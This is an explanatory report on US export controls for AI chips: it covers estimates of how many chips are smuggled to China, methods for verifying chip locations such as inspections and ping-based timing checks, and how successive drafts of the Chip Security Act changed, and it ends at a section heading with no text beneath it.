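# Location verification for AI chips and the displacement of smuggling

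## Why do governments want to track AI chips, and how many are smuggled?

AI chips are processors built for training and running AI models. Most of the chips that governments restrict are graphics processing units (GPUs) for data centres, which do huge numbers of calculations in parallel and work together in groups of hundreds or thousands. Since October 2022 the United States has limited exports of the most capable AI chips to China and certain other countries. Many still reach China through diversion, which is the movement of an exported chip to a place or user that its export terms do not allow.

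Location verification is any method of checking where an exported chip is, from site inspections to signals sent by the chip. Researchers and members of Congress have proposed it because the US government usually knows little about where a chip is once a buyer abroad has it. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says that chips are indisputably being diverted to China but that the volume is unknown. It concludes that location checks would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but would have serious shortcomings. One worry is that if only some chips are checked, smugglers will switch to untracked hardware, other routes, or rented computing.

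### What the United States restricts

*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, says that states want a lead in the most powerful chips because it brings geopolitical and technological advantage. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, has more specific concerns. Its newest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), lists more effective weapons, coordinated cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation among the uses that advanced computing could support.

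The controls have changed several times. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted all chips above certain performance limits. Nvidia, the American designer with an estimated 80 to 95 percent of the market, then sold China two slightly weaker models, the A800 and H800. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), puts the loss in performance at only 10 to 30 percent. An update in October 2023 banned both models. Nvidia responded with the H20, a much weaker chip. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before April 2025, when Commerce began requiring a licence for them too.

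Commerce lifted that restriction in July 2025, and China then restricted H20 imports itself. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China during the roughly three-month ban. Epoch AI notes that gray-market demand seemed to ease when the ban first ended. This evidence is thin, but it fits the idea that buyers shift between legal and illegal supply as one or the other becomes harder to obtain. Since December 2025, Washington has also allowed sales of the stronger H200. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026.

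The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting conditions. The rule also requires a licence for chips going to data centres anywhere in the world that will supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China. Previously, Chinese firms could generally rent chips abroad that they were barred from buying. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a clear long-term trend towards wider controls, advancing "in fits and starts".

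### How BIS enforces the controls

In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the CSET report, describes the ordinary tools BIS uses to find diverted chips. The agency studies trade and licensing data, draws on intelligence and industry tips, receives voluntary disclosures from companies that have broken the rules, and carries out end-use checks, which are visits abroad to see whether goods are where the buyer said they would be. These methods have caught smugglers and led to several US indictments, but Feldgoise does not expect them to stop every smuggled chip. The aim is to find and break up the large smuggling rings.

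The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has few resources to enforce export controls. When Grunewald and Fist wrote in June 2025, it had about $55 million a year to enforce all of its controls, including those on Russia and China, and six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. They calculated that the profits from just three reported smuggling cases were more than double that budget. Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments also reportedly limit what BIS staff can investigate inside China. BIS therefore relies largely on exporters to screen their customers and report anything suspicious.

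### Where sight of a chip is lost

Exporters are badly placed to track AI chips because the designer rarely sells them to the people who will use them. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but a contract manufacturer makes them abroad. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC made more than 90 percent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023. The chips then go to a server maker such as Supermicro or Dell, which typically builds eight GPUs into one machine. A distributor buys the server and may sell it to a reseller, who may sell it to another, before it reaches an AI laboratory or a cloud company. Nvidia often negotiates large orders together with the buyer and the server maker, but it may never deal with the user on smaller ones.

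Feldgoise told Tavenner that each of these transactions is an opening for smuggling. A seller knows its own customer, or at least the name, address and purpose the customer has given, but knows much less about that customer's customers. A front company needs to satisfy only one seller in the chain. According to Grunewald and Fist, such a company can be set up cheaply within days, while investigators may need years to uncover what it has done. Most of these sales happen outside the United States, so American law enforcement has few chances to intervene.

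The law also gives sellers little reason to look further. An exporter faces criminal penalties only for a wilful violation. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that a company knew about a violation, but Grunewald and Fist cite reports that it is reluctant to, so a company that does only the minimum of checking is fairly safe. They proposed that owners notify BIS whenever more than 100 controlled items change location or owner abroad within three months, which no general rule required when they wrote. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers, the magazine that published *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, that BIS had no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. Location checks would fill this gap, and a check that found a device in the wrong country would also point investigators to the companies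 that had sold it.

Chinese demand for smuggled chips is strong. Grunewald and Fist estimate that in mid-2025 the best banned chip was about seven times as powerful for training as the best one China could legally import, and two to three times as powerful as the best Chinese design. Selling a controlled chip is not a crime inside China. How much extra buyers pay is less clear. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones did in the United States, while Epoch AI allows for resale at one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. This premium is about the closest thing to a public measure of what enforcement costs smugglers. If the lower figure is right, enforcement cost them very little in 2024.

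### Estimates of the volume

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, but several statistical models estimate the total from a list of known cases.

The models use two units, and mixing them causes much confusion. One is the number of chips. The other is the H100-equivalent, which measures computing power relative to Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2023. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, calculates it by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. By this measure, an older A100 equals about a third of an H100, and a recent B200 equals more than two. The unit is a rough guide because it leaves out memory and software, which also matter to users.

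Grunewald and Fist made the first detailed model of chip smuggling. In 2023 they had given even odds that a concerted smuggling effort would bring more than 12,500 chips into China during 2024. By June 2025 they estimated that the number for 2024 was between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. They used a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain quantity many thousands of times and records the spread of results. The pathway they considered most likely was a market of 38 to 150 small vendors, each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month. They based the number of vendors on the Wall Street Journal, which had found about 70 sellers advertising restricted chips, and on their own search of Chinese marketplaces, which found a similar number. In a second, less likely pathway, cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia ordered chips in bulk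 and sent some of them on to China.

On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of those two ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips sold per vendor each year. That gives roughly 118,000 chips, not far from the published median. The low ends multiply to fewer than 8,000 chips and the high ends to 1.8 million. Nearly all of that spread comes from the sales figure, which is based on a handful of orders that smugglers described to journalists. Grunewald and Fist concede that they modelled the ways smuggling could succeed more than the ways it could fail, which would raise the estimate.

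Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk projected a figure for 2025 from the CNAS figure for 2024. In April 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, published a larger model that combines two estimates. The diversion estimate starts from public allegations about chips leaving the legitimate supply chain, discounts them for error, and scales them up for undetected cases. The resale estimate is calculated much as CNAS did, by multiplying the number of vendors inside China by sales per vendor. Every smuggled chip has to be both diverted and resold, so the two estimates should be about equal. The median was 530,000 H100-equivalents for diversion and 700,000 for resale, and the combined estimate was 660,000.

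Epoch AI set its results beside the others, with 90 percent ranges in brackets:

| Model | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| ChinaTalk, building on CNAS for 2024 | 2024–25 | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000), as summed by Epoch AI | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
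| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The figures are not independent, so they confirm one another less than they appear to. ChinaTalk's estimate builds on the one from CNAS, and the resale half of Epoch AI's estimate uses the CNAS vendor count, so a mistake about those 70-odd sellers would affect all the figures.

CSET's interview opens with a figure of over 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025, which Tavenner attributes only to "one estimate". The closest original estimate is Epoch AI's 466,000. The 452,000 in the table is a measure of computing power, and the matching number of chips is lower. CSIS cites unnamed analysts for a higher figure of more than 1 million deliberately weakened Nvidia chips reaching China through gray markets. That figure deserves caution because Grunewald and Fist cite a Reuters report that Nvidia shipped about 1 million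 H20s in 2024, and those were weakened chips that China bought legally.

Customs records provide a check on smuggling estimates that does not depend on counting vendors. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of the corresponding exports. This gap makes the lowest smuggling estimates harder to believe, but it could have innocent causes, since customs offices classify goods differently, and Juniewicz claims only that the pattern is consistent with smuggling.

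### Why the hidden share decides the total

Epoch AI's list of known smuggling cases covers about 157,000 chips, with the computing power of about 282,000 H100s. Feldgoise treats known cases as a minimum because investigators and reporters can list only what they have found. That reasoning holds for proven cases, but Epoch AI calls its own list neither a floor nor a ceiling, because courts have yet to test most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power on the list. Grunewald notes that in one of them, Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all of the chips it had been unable to locate.

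Dividing the number of chips in known smuggling cases by the share of smuggling that comes to light gives an estimate of the total. Suppose the evidence firmly supports 150,000 smuggled chips. The total is just under 190,000 if that is 80 percent of the trade, 600,000 if it is 25 percent, and 1.5 million if it is 10 percent. Epoch AI's range for this share is 10 to 80 percent in its main text (10 to 60 in a footnote), with a middle value of about 25 percent. The share is the most influential number in the diversion half of the model, but nobody has measured it for chips, so Epoch AI took guidance from detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

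Congressional hearings have not narrowed the range of estimates. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate on 3 December 2026 that he probably became aware of possible smuggling into China around 2025, but he did not say how many chips were diverted. The Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) identifies that number as the most important information still missing.

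### Deterrence and displacement

If fewer tracked chips were smuggled after location checks were introduced, we would need a few ideas from criminology to interpret the drop. Burglary illustrates them simply.

A street has twenty burglaries a year, ten on each side. The households on the north side fit alarms, and the next year they suffer only four. The alarms have prevented six burglaries on that side through deterrence, which means discouraging an offence by making it riskier or more trouble for the offender. But burglaries on the south side rise from ten to thirteen, because some of the burglars have crossed the road. This is displacement, the movement of an offence to another target, place, time or method after one has been protected. Three of the six burglaries prevented on the north side have moved to the south side, so the displacement rate is 50 percent and the whole street has three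 fewer burglaries than before.

The southern households did nothing and are worse off. When one party's precaution affects others like this, economists call the effect an externality. This one is harmful, but a precaution can also benefit others. If burglars had known that half the houses had alarms but not which ones, they might have avoided the whole street, and the southern households would have been protected without paying for it.

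The same calculation applies to chips, but computing power is a better unit than the number of devices because a buyer who loses one B200 may use several older chips instead. If location checks kept 100,000 H100-equivalents of tracked hardware out of China and the displacement rate were 60 percent, China would have a net loss of 40,000 H100-equivalents. Nobody knows the rate, and it can't be worked out from the smuggling estimates alone, because Epoch AI's model covers only hardware that physically enters China. If a company gave up on smuggled servers and rented the same chips in another country, the change would look like a success for enforcement in that model.

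Chinese companies rent a significant amount of computing power. Epoch AI's median estimate implies that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. Grunewald thinks smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely together probably make up almost half. Diversion of tracked chips could therefore fall without reducing the restricted computing power that China obtains. Showing a reduction would require following untracked chips, other routes and rented servers over the same period.

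## How can a chip's location be checked, and how accurately?

The simplest way to check a chip's location is to inspect it in person. A chip can also respond automatically to a signal, and its response time sets a maximum distance between it and the sender. CSET reviewed five kinds of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, inference from network connections and signal timing.

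CSET asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Roughly, a regulator should be able to confirm the result without relying on the owner's word, and the result should be precise enough to distinguish a permitted place from a forbidden one. The result should also be hard for the owner to falsify, and the regulator should be able to repeat the check as the chip ages and changes hands. Only physical inspection and ping-based location verification, the timing method, met all four criteria. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the other methods fall short on security, and that some also fall short on verifiability or accuracy.

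### Inspections and inventories

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how inspections would run. It considers only methods that could start within about a year. Before a physical inspection, the company would give inspectors its export licence, a plan of its server racks and a list of serial numbers. Inspectors would then compare a random sample of chips with the list, take photographs and file a report. They should also test that the machines work. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with Supermicro used non-working replicas to stand in for servers that had already gone to China.

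Inspectors can check a random sample instead of every chip. If a tenth of the chips at a large site are missing, a random sample of 30 has a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9³⁰). If only one chip in a hundred is missing, the chance falls to 26 percent. Sampling is therefore much better at detecting the diversion of many chips than the loss of a few at a time, which suits BIS's aim of breaking up the large smuggling rings.

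The list of serial numbers is a bigger problem than the sampling. An inspector can confirm that a chip is in the right place only if a record shows where it should be. BIS's licence applications and export filings show what companies have shipped over the years, not what each site holds today. Its general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Only data centres with Data Center Validated End User status must keep such logs and report twice a year, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could ask the same of others. Even without a list, an inspector may notice that a building is far too small for the chips it should hold.

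Physical inspections also take a lot of labour, and BIS has few officers in Asia to carry them out. Avellar and Grunewald propose letting accredited private auditors do much of the work, but BIS has no system for accrediting them.

In a mail-in inspection, BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners a day or two to send those chips by courier to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. The short deadline provides evidence of location because a chip that arrives in time was probably already in the country. Removing chips for inspection should be manageable for data centres, which already replace chips that fail. One study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, an American research facility, found that staff replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year, or roughly five chips. Embassies would have more work to do, since they would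 need secure storage and staff who can identify a chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

Video inspections can use fixed cameras that watch a server room continuously, or an employee can carry a camera through the building while following an auditor's unscripted instructions. In arms control, the International Atomic Energy Agency watches nuclear material with cameras in tamper-indicating containers, and United Nations inspectors installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands in Iraq. But the agency's early approach relied heavily on inspecting particular facilities, which Avellar and Grunewald say contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Similarly, inspecting a known data centre by any method can show that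 chips are missing, but not where they went.

Operators keep track of their own equipment with inventory management software. These tools cost a regulator little, but the company under inspection supplies the information. Paper records have the same weakness. Avellar and Grunewald considered tracing a random sample of chips through invoices, shipping documents and warehouse logs, and rated the method's effectiveness as low except against fairly unsophisticated smugglers.

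### Satellites and networks

GPS works badly in a data centre because the satellite signals are too weak to get through the walls, and GPS positions are easy to falsify, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Topology-based methods infer a chip's location from the networks it connects to, rather than measuring it directly. If its traffic reaches the internet through a Malaysian provider, for instance, it is probably in Malaysia. *Chip Wall*, a law journal note by Shao (2026), divides the field into asset-reported, topology-based and delay-based methods. The first term suggests why GPS is a poor basis for enforcement, since the device reports its own location.

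Engineers interviewed for Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describe another possible method, in which neighbouring systems keep checking that the others are still there. This would show that the machines are still together, but not where they are. The article concludes that no single approach works best everywhere, because the precision needed depends on the type of chip and the borders involved.

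The two main assessments agree about most of these methods:

| Method | CSET's four criteria | Effectiveness according to Avellar and Grunewald |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Meets all four | High |
| Mail-in inspection | Falls short | High |
| Video inspection | Falls short | Medium |
| Inventory management tools | Falls short | Not rated separately |
| Satellite or topology-based geolocation | Falls short | Not rated |
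| Ping-based location verification | Meets all four | High |

CSET and Avellar and Grunewald disagree about mail-in inspections, probably because their standards differ. Avellar and Grunewald count a method as useful if it makes smuggling more expensive, even if a determined smuggler could get past it. CSET wanted methods that meet every criterion, and judged mail-in inspections not secure enough.

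### How a ping limits the distance

In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank where Grunewald works, published an early design for timing checks on AI chips in *Location Verification for AI Chips*. The paper compared several ways of locating a chip and favoured timing, which is much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify. Later proposals have kept the design's basic procedure.

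The check begins when a trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a message. The chip proves its identity by signing its reply with a secret cryptographic key unique to it. This signed statement of identity is called an attestation. If the landmark's message contains a new random number each time, the chip can't prepare its reply in advance. According to R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, these keys belong to a secure enclave called the trusted execution environment, which is isolated from the operating system of the server that contains the chip.

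The landmark also times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. The time covers the journey out and back, so only half of it counts towards the distance:

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark. Suppose the chip is licensed for a data centre in Kuala Lumpur and the landmark is in the same city. Hainan, China's southern island province, is about 1,900 km away, so a chip that responds in 10 milliseconds is not there or anywhere on the Chinese mainland. It could still be in Singapore or southern Thailand, because the check does not show its exact location. But officials "can rule out that the chip is further away", Grunewald told Transformer.

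This limit holds even though real networks add delay. If the chip is 600 km from the landmark, a signal in a perfectly straight fibre would need 6 milliseconds for the round trip. The actual cable bends around coasts and cities, which adds perhaps 2 milliseconds, and the routers and the chip's own signing take another 2. The landmark measures 10 milliseconds and calculates a maximum distance of 1,000 km. The chip is still inside a circle of that radius, because detours and queues can only make the circle larger. A regulator who wanted a limit that holds for any kind of link could use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which would give 1,500 km for the same reply.

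Only a fast reply narrows down a chip's location much. A reply that takes 30 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 3,000 km, and around Kuala Lumpur that area includes both the licensed data centre and much of southern China. A slow reply may mean that the chip has moved or just that the network is busy. The check can usually confirm that a chip is in its proper place, but it can't prove that a chip is somewhere else, so investigators still need to follow up when a chip fails.

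Additional landmarks narrow the area, because the chip must be inside all of the circles at once. If two landmarks are 1,500 km apart and each puts the chip within 1,000 km, the chip must be in the lens-shaped overlap, which is about 1,300 km long and 500 km across at its widest. A landmark close to the chip helps much more than another distant one. Nearby landmarks matter most when a permitted site is close to a country where the chip is not allowed, because only a very fast reply can then rule that country out.

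### How accurate the check is in practice

CSET puts the accuracy of ping-based checks at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is about a thirtieth of the limit in the Kuala Lumpur example. By the same formula, guaranteeing 20 miles from timing alone would require the whole exchange to take no more than 0.32 milliseconds, including delays from bends in the cable and the chip's own processing. This requires a landmark very close by and a fast, steady connection, so most chips would get a looser limit. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign document in favour of mandatory checks, gives a figure of about 50 miles, which allows 0.8 milliseconds.

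The number of landmarks affects how often a check comes close to its best case. CSET considered networks of 39 to 500 landmark servers, according to the R Street Institute. AI Frontiers reports that fewer than 500 would be enough for good accuracy worldwide.

Even a check accurate to 20 miles can't reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart. It might not distinguish a site in Singapore from one across the strait in Johor, Malaysia. That would matter to an investigator looking for a particular building, or to a regulator whose licences name individual sites. It matters less for the main question of whether a chip has gone to China. For chips sent to most of Southeast Asia, accuracy to within several hundred kilometres would be enough to answer that.

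### What the checks would cost

Cost estimates have risen since 2024, when IAPS expected a software-only system to cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald, who cite the same 2024 design, estimate up to $1 million just to develop the firmware, the low-level code built into the chip, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. Over five years, the servers would cost $12.5 million to $62.5 million, which is still small compared with the chipmakers' profits. CSET calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial".

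CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare ping checks with physical inspections, modelling what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would probably detect. Feldgoise told Tavenner that physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than ping checks in any scenario.

Much of this advantage probably arises because a network of landmarks costs about the same whether it checks many chips or few, while every extra inspection adds travel and staff time. At $12.5 million a year, the top of Avellar and Grunewald's range, the network would cost $125 per chip if it checked 100,000 chips and $12.50 per chip if it checked a million. CSET also expects ping checks to scale better as the number of chips in use grows.

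The simulation's 10 million scenarios make the result look stronger than it is, because each scenario is a set of assumed values rather than an observation of smuggling. The unanimous result does show that the ranking holds for every combination of values CSET tried, but the ranking could still be wrong if all the scenarios share an error. The real share of diverted chips that a ping system would catch can only be measured once a system is working. Detections per dollar also leave out the investigation that each suspicious chip needs before BIS can punish anybody.

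For this reason CSET would keep physical inspections as a supplement. Avellar and Grunewald similarly propose running ping checks continuously and following up on anomalies with a video inspection or a visit. CSET would also make one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after a resale, and would have a third party certified by BIS run the servers. A chip company running the servers would have a conflict of interest, since it would be reporting on its own customers.

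### Which chips can answer

A ping check is only useful on chips that can prove their identity (attestation), and public accounts differ on which ones can. Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own version, which estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia-run servers. Nvidia's version will reportedly start with Blackwell, the generation after the H100. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia says that only Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin, support attestation.

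These reports may be consistent. The H100 demonstration shows that the check can work on older hardware, while Nvidia's statement may describe only what its current product, Fleet Intelligence, supports. Enforcement still needs a supported product, however. If Nvidia does not extend support to earlier generations, the checks will miss the A100s, H100s and H200s already in use abroad. R Street Institute also notes that some export-controlled chips have no trusted execution environment.

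How many older chips a system could cover depends on where the signing takes place. According to R Street Institute, CSET compared three options. Signing in software is the cheapest and least secure. Signing in dedicated hardware is the most secure, but it can't cover chips that Nvidia has already sold. CSET recommended signing in firmware, which is more secure than ordinary software and can be updated on chips already in use. The 2024 IAPS design relied on software alone, so CSET's choice is more secure but more expensive.

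R Street Institute, which opposes mandatory tracking, considers the firmware option the least bad of the three. It objects that the trusted execution environment exists to protect customers' data, and that connecting it to a tracking network would weaken that protection. Transformer, by contrast, says a timing check would keep the data on a chip from being exposed. The risk probably depends on how narrow the new connection is. Avellar and Grunewald specify a limited interface that handles only the exchange with the landmarks, but engineers would still have to secure it.

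In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in one bill before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises his interview with MIT Technology Review, adds that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. Foster's account is second-hand, but the H100 prototype and Nvidia's own product both support it. The technology works on some chips, but it is not yet clear how well it would work across a large, mixed fleet whose owners may not want to cooperate.

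No published method is secure against every well-resourced adversary, and a ping check is only as trustworthy as the chip's keys and the landmark servers. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose relying less on stored keys by identifying each GPU from distinctive features of its hardware. They re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests.

### What a location does not reveal

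A ping check can locate a chip only when it is switched on and connected to a network. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the check gives little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. The first sign that a shipment never reached its destination may be that its chips fail to report on the date they should have been running.

A chip may stop responding because it has been diverted, because it has failed, or because the data centre has lost its connection. At the replacement rate in the supercomputing study, a fleet of 100,000 chips would lose about 450 a year to ordinary faults. Investigators would need maintenance records, and perhaps an inspection, to distinguish these failed chips from stolen or resold ones.

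A chip's location is also of little use without a record of where the chip should be. A chip found in Thailand may be there in violation of export controls or after a legal resale. IAPS therefore recommended combining its timing check with a central register of chips, and Avellar and Grunewald proposed that BIS keep a register of serial numbers and owners.

Above all, a chip's location does not show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or could be part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. A ping would give the same result in both cases, and so would an inspection that only compared serial numbers. If a Chinese company rents the chip over the internet, the hardware stays where its licence says it should be.

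Avellar and Grunewald treat identifying a chip's user as a separate problem from locating the chip, with its own checks. Sellers can investigate who owns and controls a customer before a sale, but that screening stops once the chips are delivered. For rented chips, auditors could examine how much computing capacity a cloud company has given each customer. Such audits would be new to export control, and Avellar and Grunewald rate their effectiveness as medium.

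## Which tracking rules are proposed or in use?

Three kinds of tracking for AI chips are publicly known. The Chip Security Act, which Congress may soon pass as part of its annual defence bill, would make the Commerce Department require some kind of check on advanced AI chips sold abroad. Nvidia plans to make some foreign customers run monitoring software called Fleet Intelligence. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments they were investigating.

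Smugglers would know more about some of these tracking measures than others. Anyone can read a law and see which chips it covers, and a company knows when Nvidia has required it to install software. Only the investigators are supposed to know which shipment carries a hidden device.

### How the Chip Security Act changed

Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the *Chip Security Act* in May 2025. In its original form, the Act would have given Commerce 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before a company exported it or transferred it abroad. Companies with an export licence would have had to report promptly to BIS if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or had been tampered with.

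The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location verification features on advanced chips, to make sure that the chips were not in countries of concern. The recommendation imposed no requirements.

The bill's demand for a location check on every chip did not last. A redraft from the same month, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), doubled the deadline to one year and listed several mechanisms that would count. Huizenga's most recent version keeps much the same list:

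- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the chips should be
- periodic statements from a reliable company, usually one with its headquarters in the United States, that it can account for all of its chips
- ping-based location verification, using a trusted landmark server
- any other method, or combination of methods, that Commerce decides can show with significant confidence that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination

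The latest version calls the company statements "attestations". They are assurances from people, unlike the cryptographic attestation by which a chip proves its identity.

Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the Act requires only one location verification mechanism and lets Commerce choose it. Commerce could satisfy the Act with audits and company statements, without collecting a signal from any chip. Some of the bill's supporters describe it more ambitiously. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, as wanting a tag on any chip that leaves the country.

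The choice matters because only physical inspections and ping checks met all of CSET's criteria. Company statements and inventory tools both rely on evidence supplied by the company under inspection. The latest version tries to limit this weakness by accepting company statements only from companies that keep continuous control of their chips, including their repair and disposal. Even the audits could vary in quality. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, notes that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, although nuclear inspectors use both surprise and scheduled visits. Commerce could require surprise visits in its rule, but the Act would not oblige it to.

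The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, an announcement from the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga. Committee chairman Brian Mast said the United States needed confidence that its exported chips would not reach the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) attributes some of the bill's urgency to an indictment a week earlier, in which prosecutors accused a Supermicro co-founder of diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

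In June 2026 Huizenga filed a further version as an amendment to the House defence bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) keeps most of what the committee approved but gives Commerce more discretion:

| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What Commerce must require | Location verification on every covered chip | A mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a destination of concern | The same, but it may vary by region and by company |
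| What triggers a report to BIS | Credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | A mechanism's failure to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern, including where there is evidence of tampering | The same, if Commerce decides to include the duty |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Assessment within one year, after which Commerce must require suitable ones within two years | Assessment within two years, after which Commerce may require suitable ones within two years | As in March |

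The last row means that improved mechanisms might not arrive until four years after the Act becomes law, and Commerce could decide not to require them.

Varying the rules by region would let Commerce concentrate on the places with the most diversion and spare customers elsewhere the expense. It could also push smuggling into regions with weaker checks, which smugglers will be able to identify if Commerce publishes its rules.

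### What would happen after a failed check

The change to the reporting duty makes a large practical difference. If a chip in a Malaysian data centre stopped answering pings, the exporter would probably have had nothing to report under the May 2025 bill, because a missing response is not credible information that a chip has moved. Under the committee's text, the missing response would lead to a report once the company had had a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. This suits ping checks much better, since they can't prove that a chip has moved.

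In another respect, the duty became narrower. The original bill covered any location or user that differed from the licence application. The committee's text covers diversion to a "destination of concern", which the June amendment defines as a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that Commerce names. A change of user in the same building would not trigger a report under this provision, nor would an unauthorised move between two countries that are not destinations of concern, although such a move might still break other export rules. The Act therefore does little about Chinese companies that rent chips abroad, which BIS addresses in its separate rule on remote access.

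Under the Act itself, a failed check would lead to reports and investigations, but the chip would keep working. The May 2025 bill required Commerce to study ways to change how illegally acquired chips function and ways to verify what work a chip is doing. The June 2026 amendment omits both studies and adds that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch (which disables a chip remotely) or geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area). That wording is weaker than a ban because the amendment leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers unchanged.

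A buyer in China would lose little if a chip already in its server room were reported to BIS, except perhaps its supplier. Most of the deterrence would therefore have to come from punishing the companies that handled the chip. The June amendment treats a violation as a breach of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so the existing penalties would apply.

Bill Foster, the Act's Democratic co-sponsor, plans to go further with a bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and a licence check before the chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A smuggled chip would then be worth less to its buyer, even if investigators never found the seller.

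### Which chips the Act would cover

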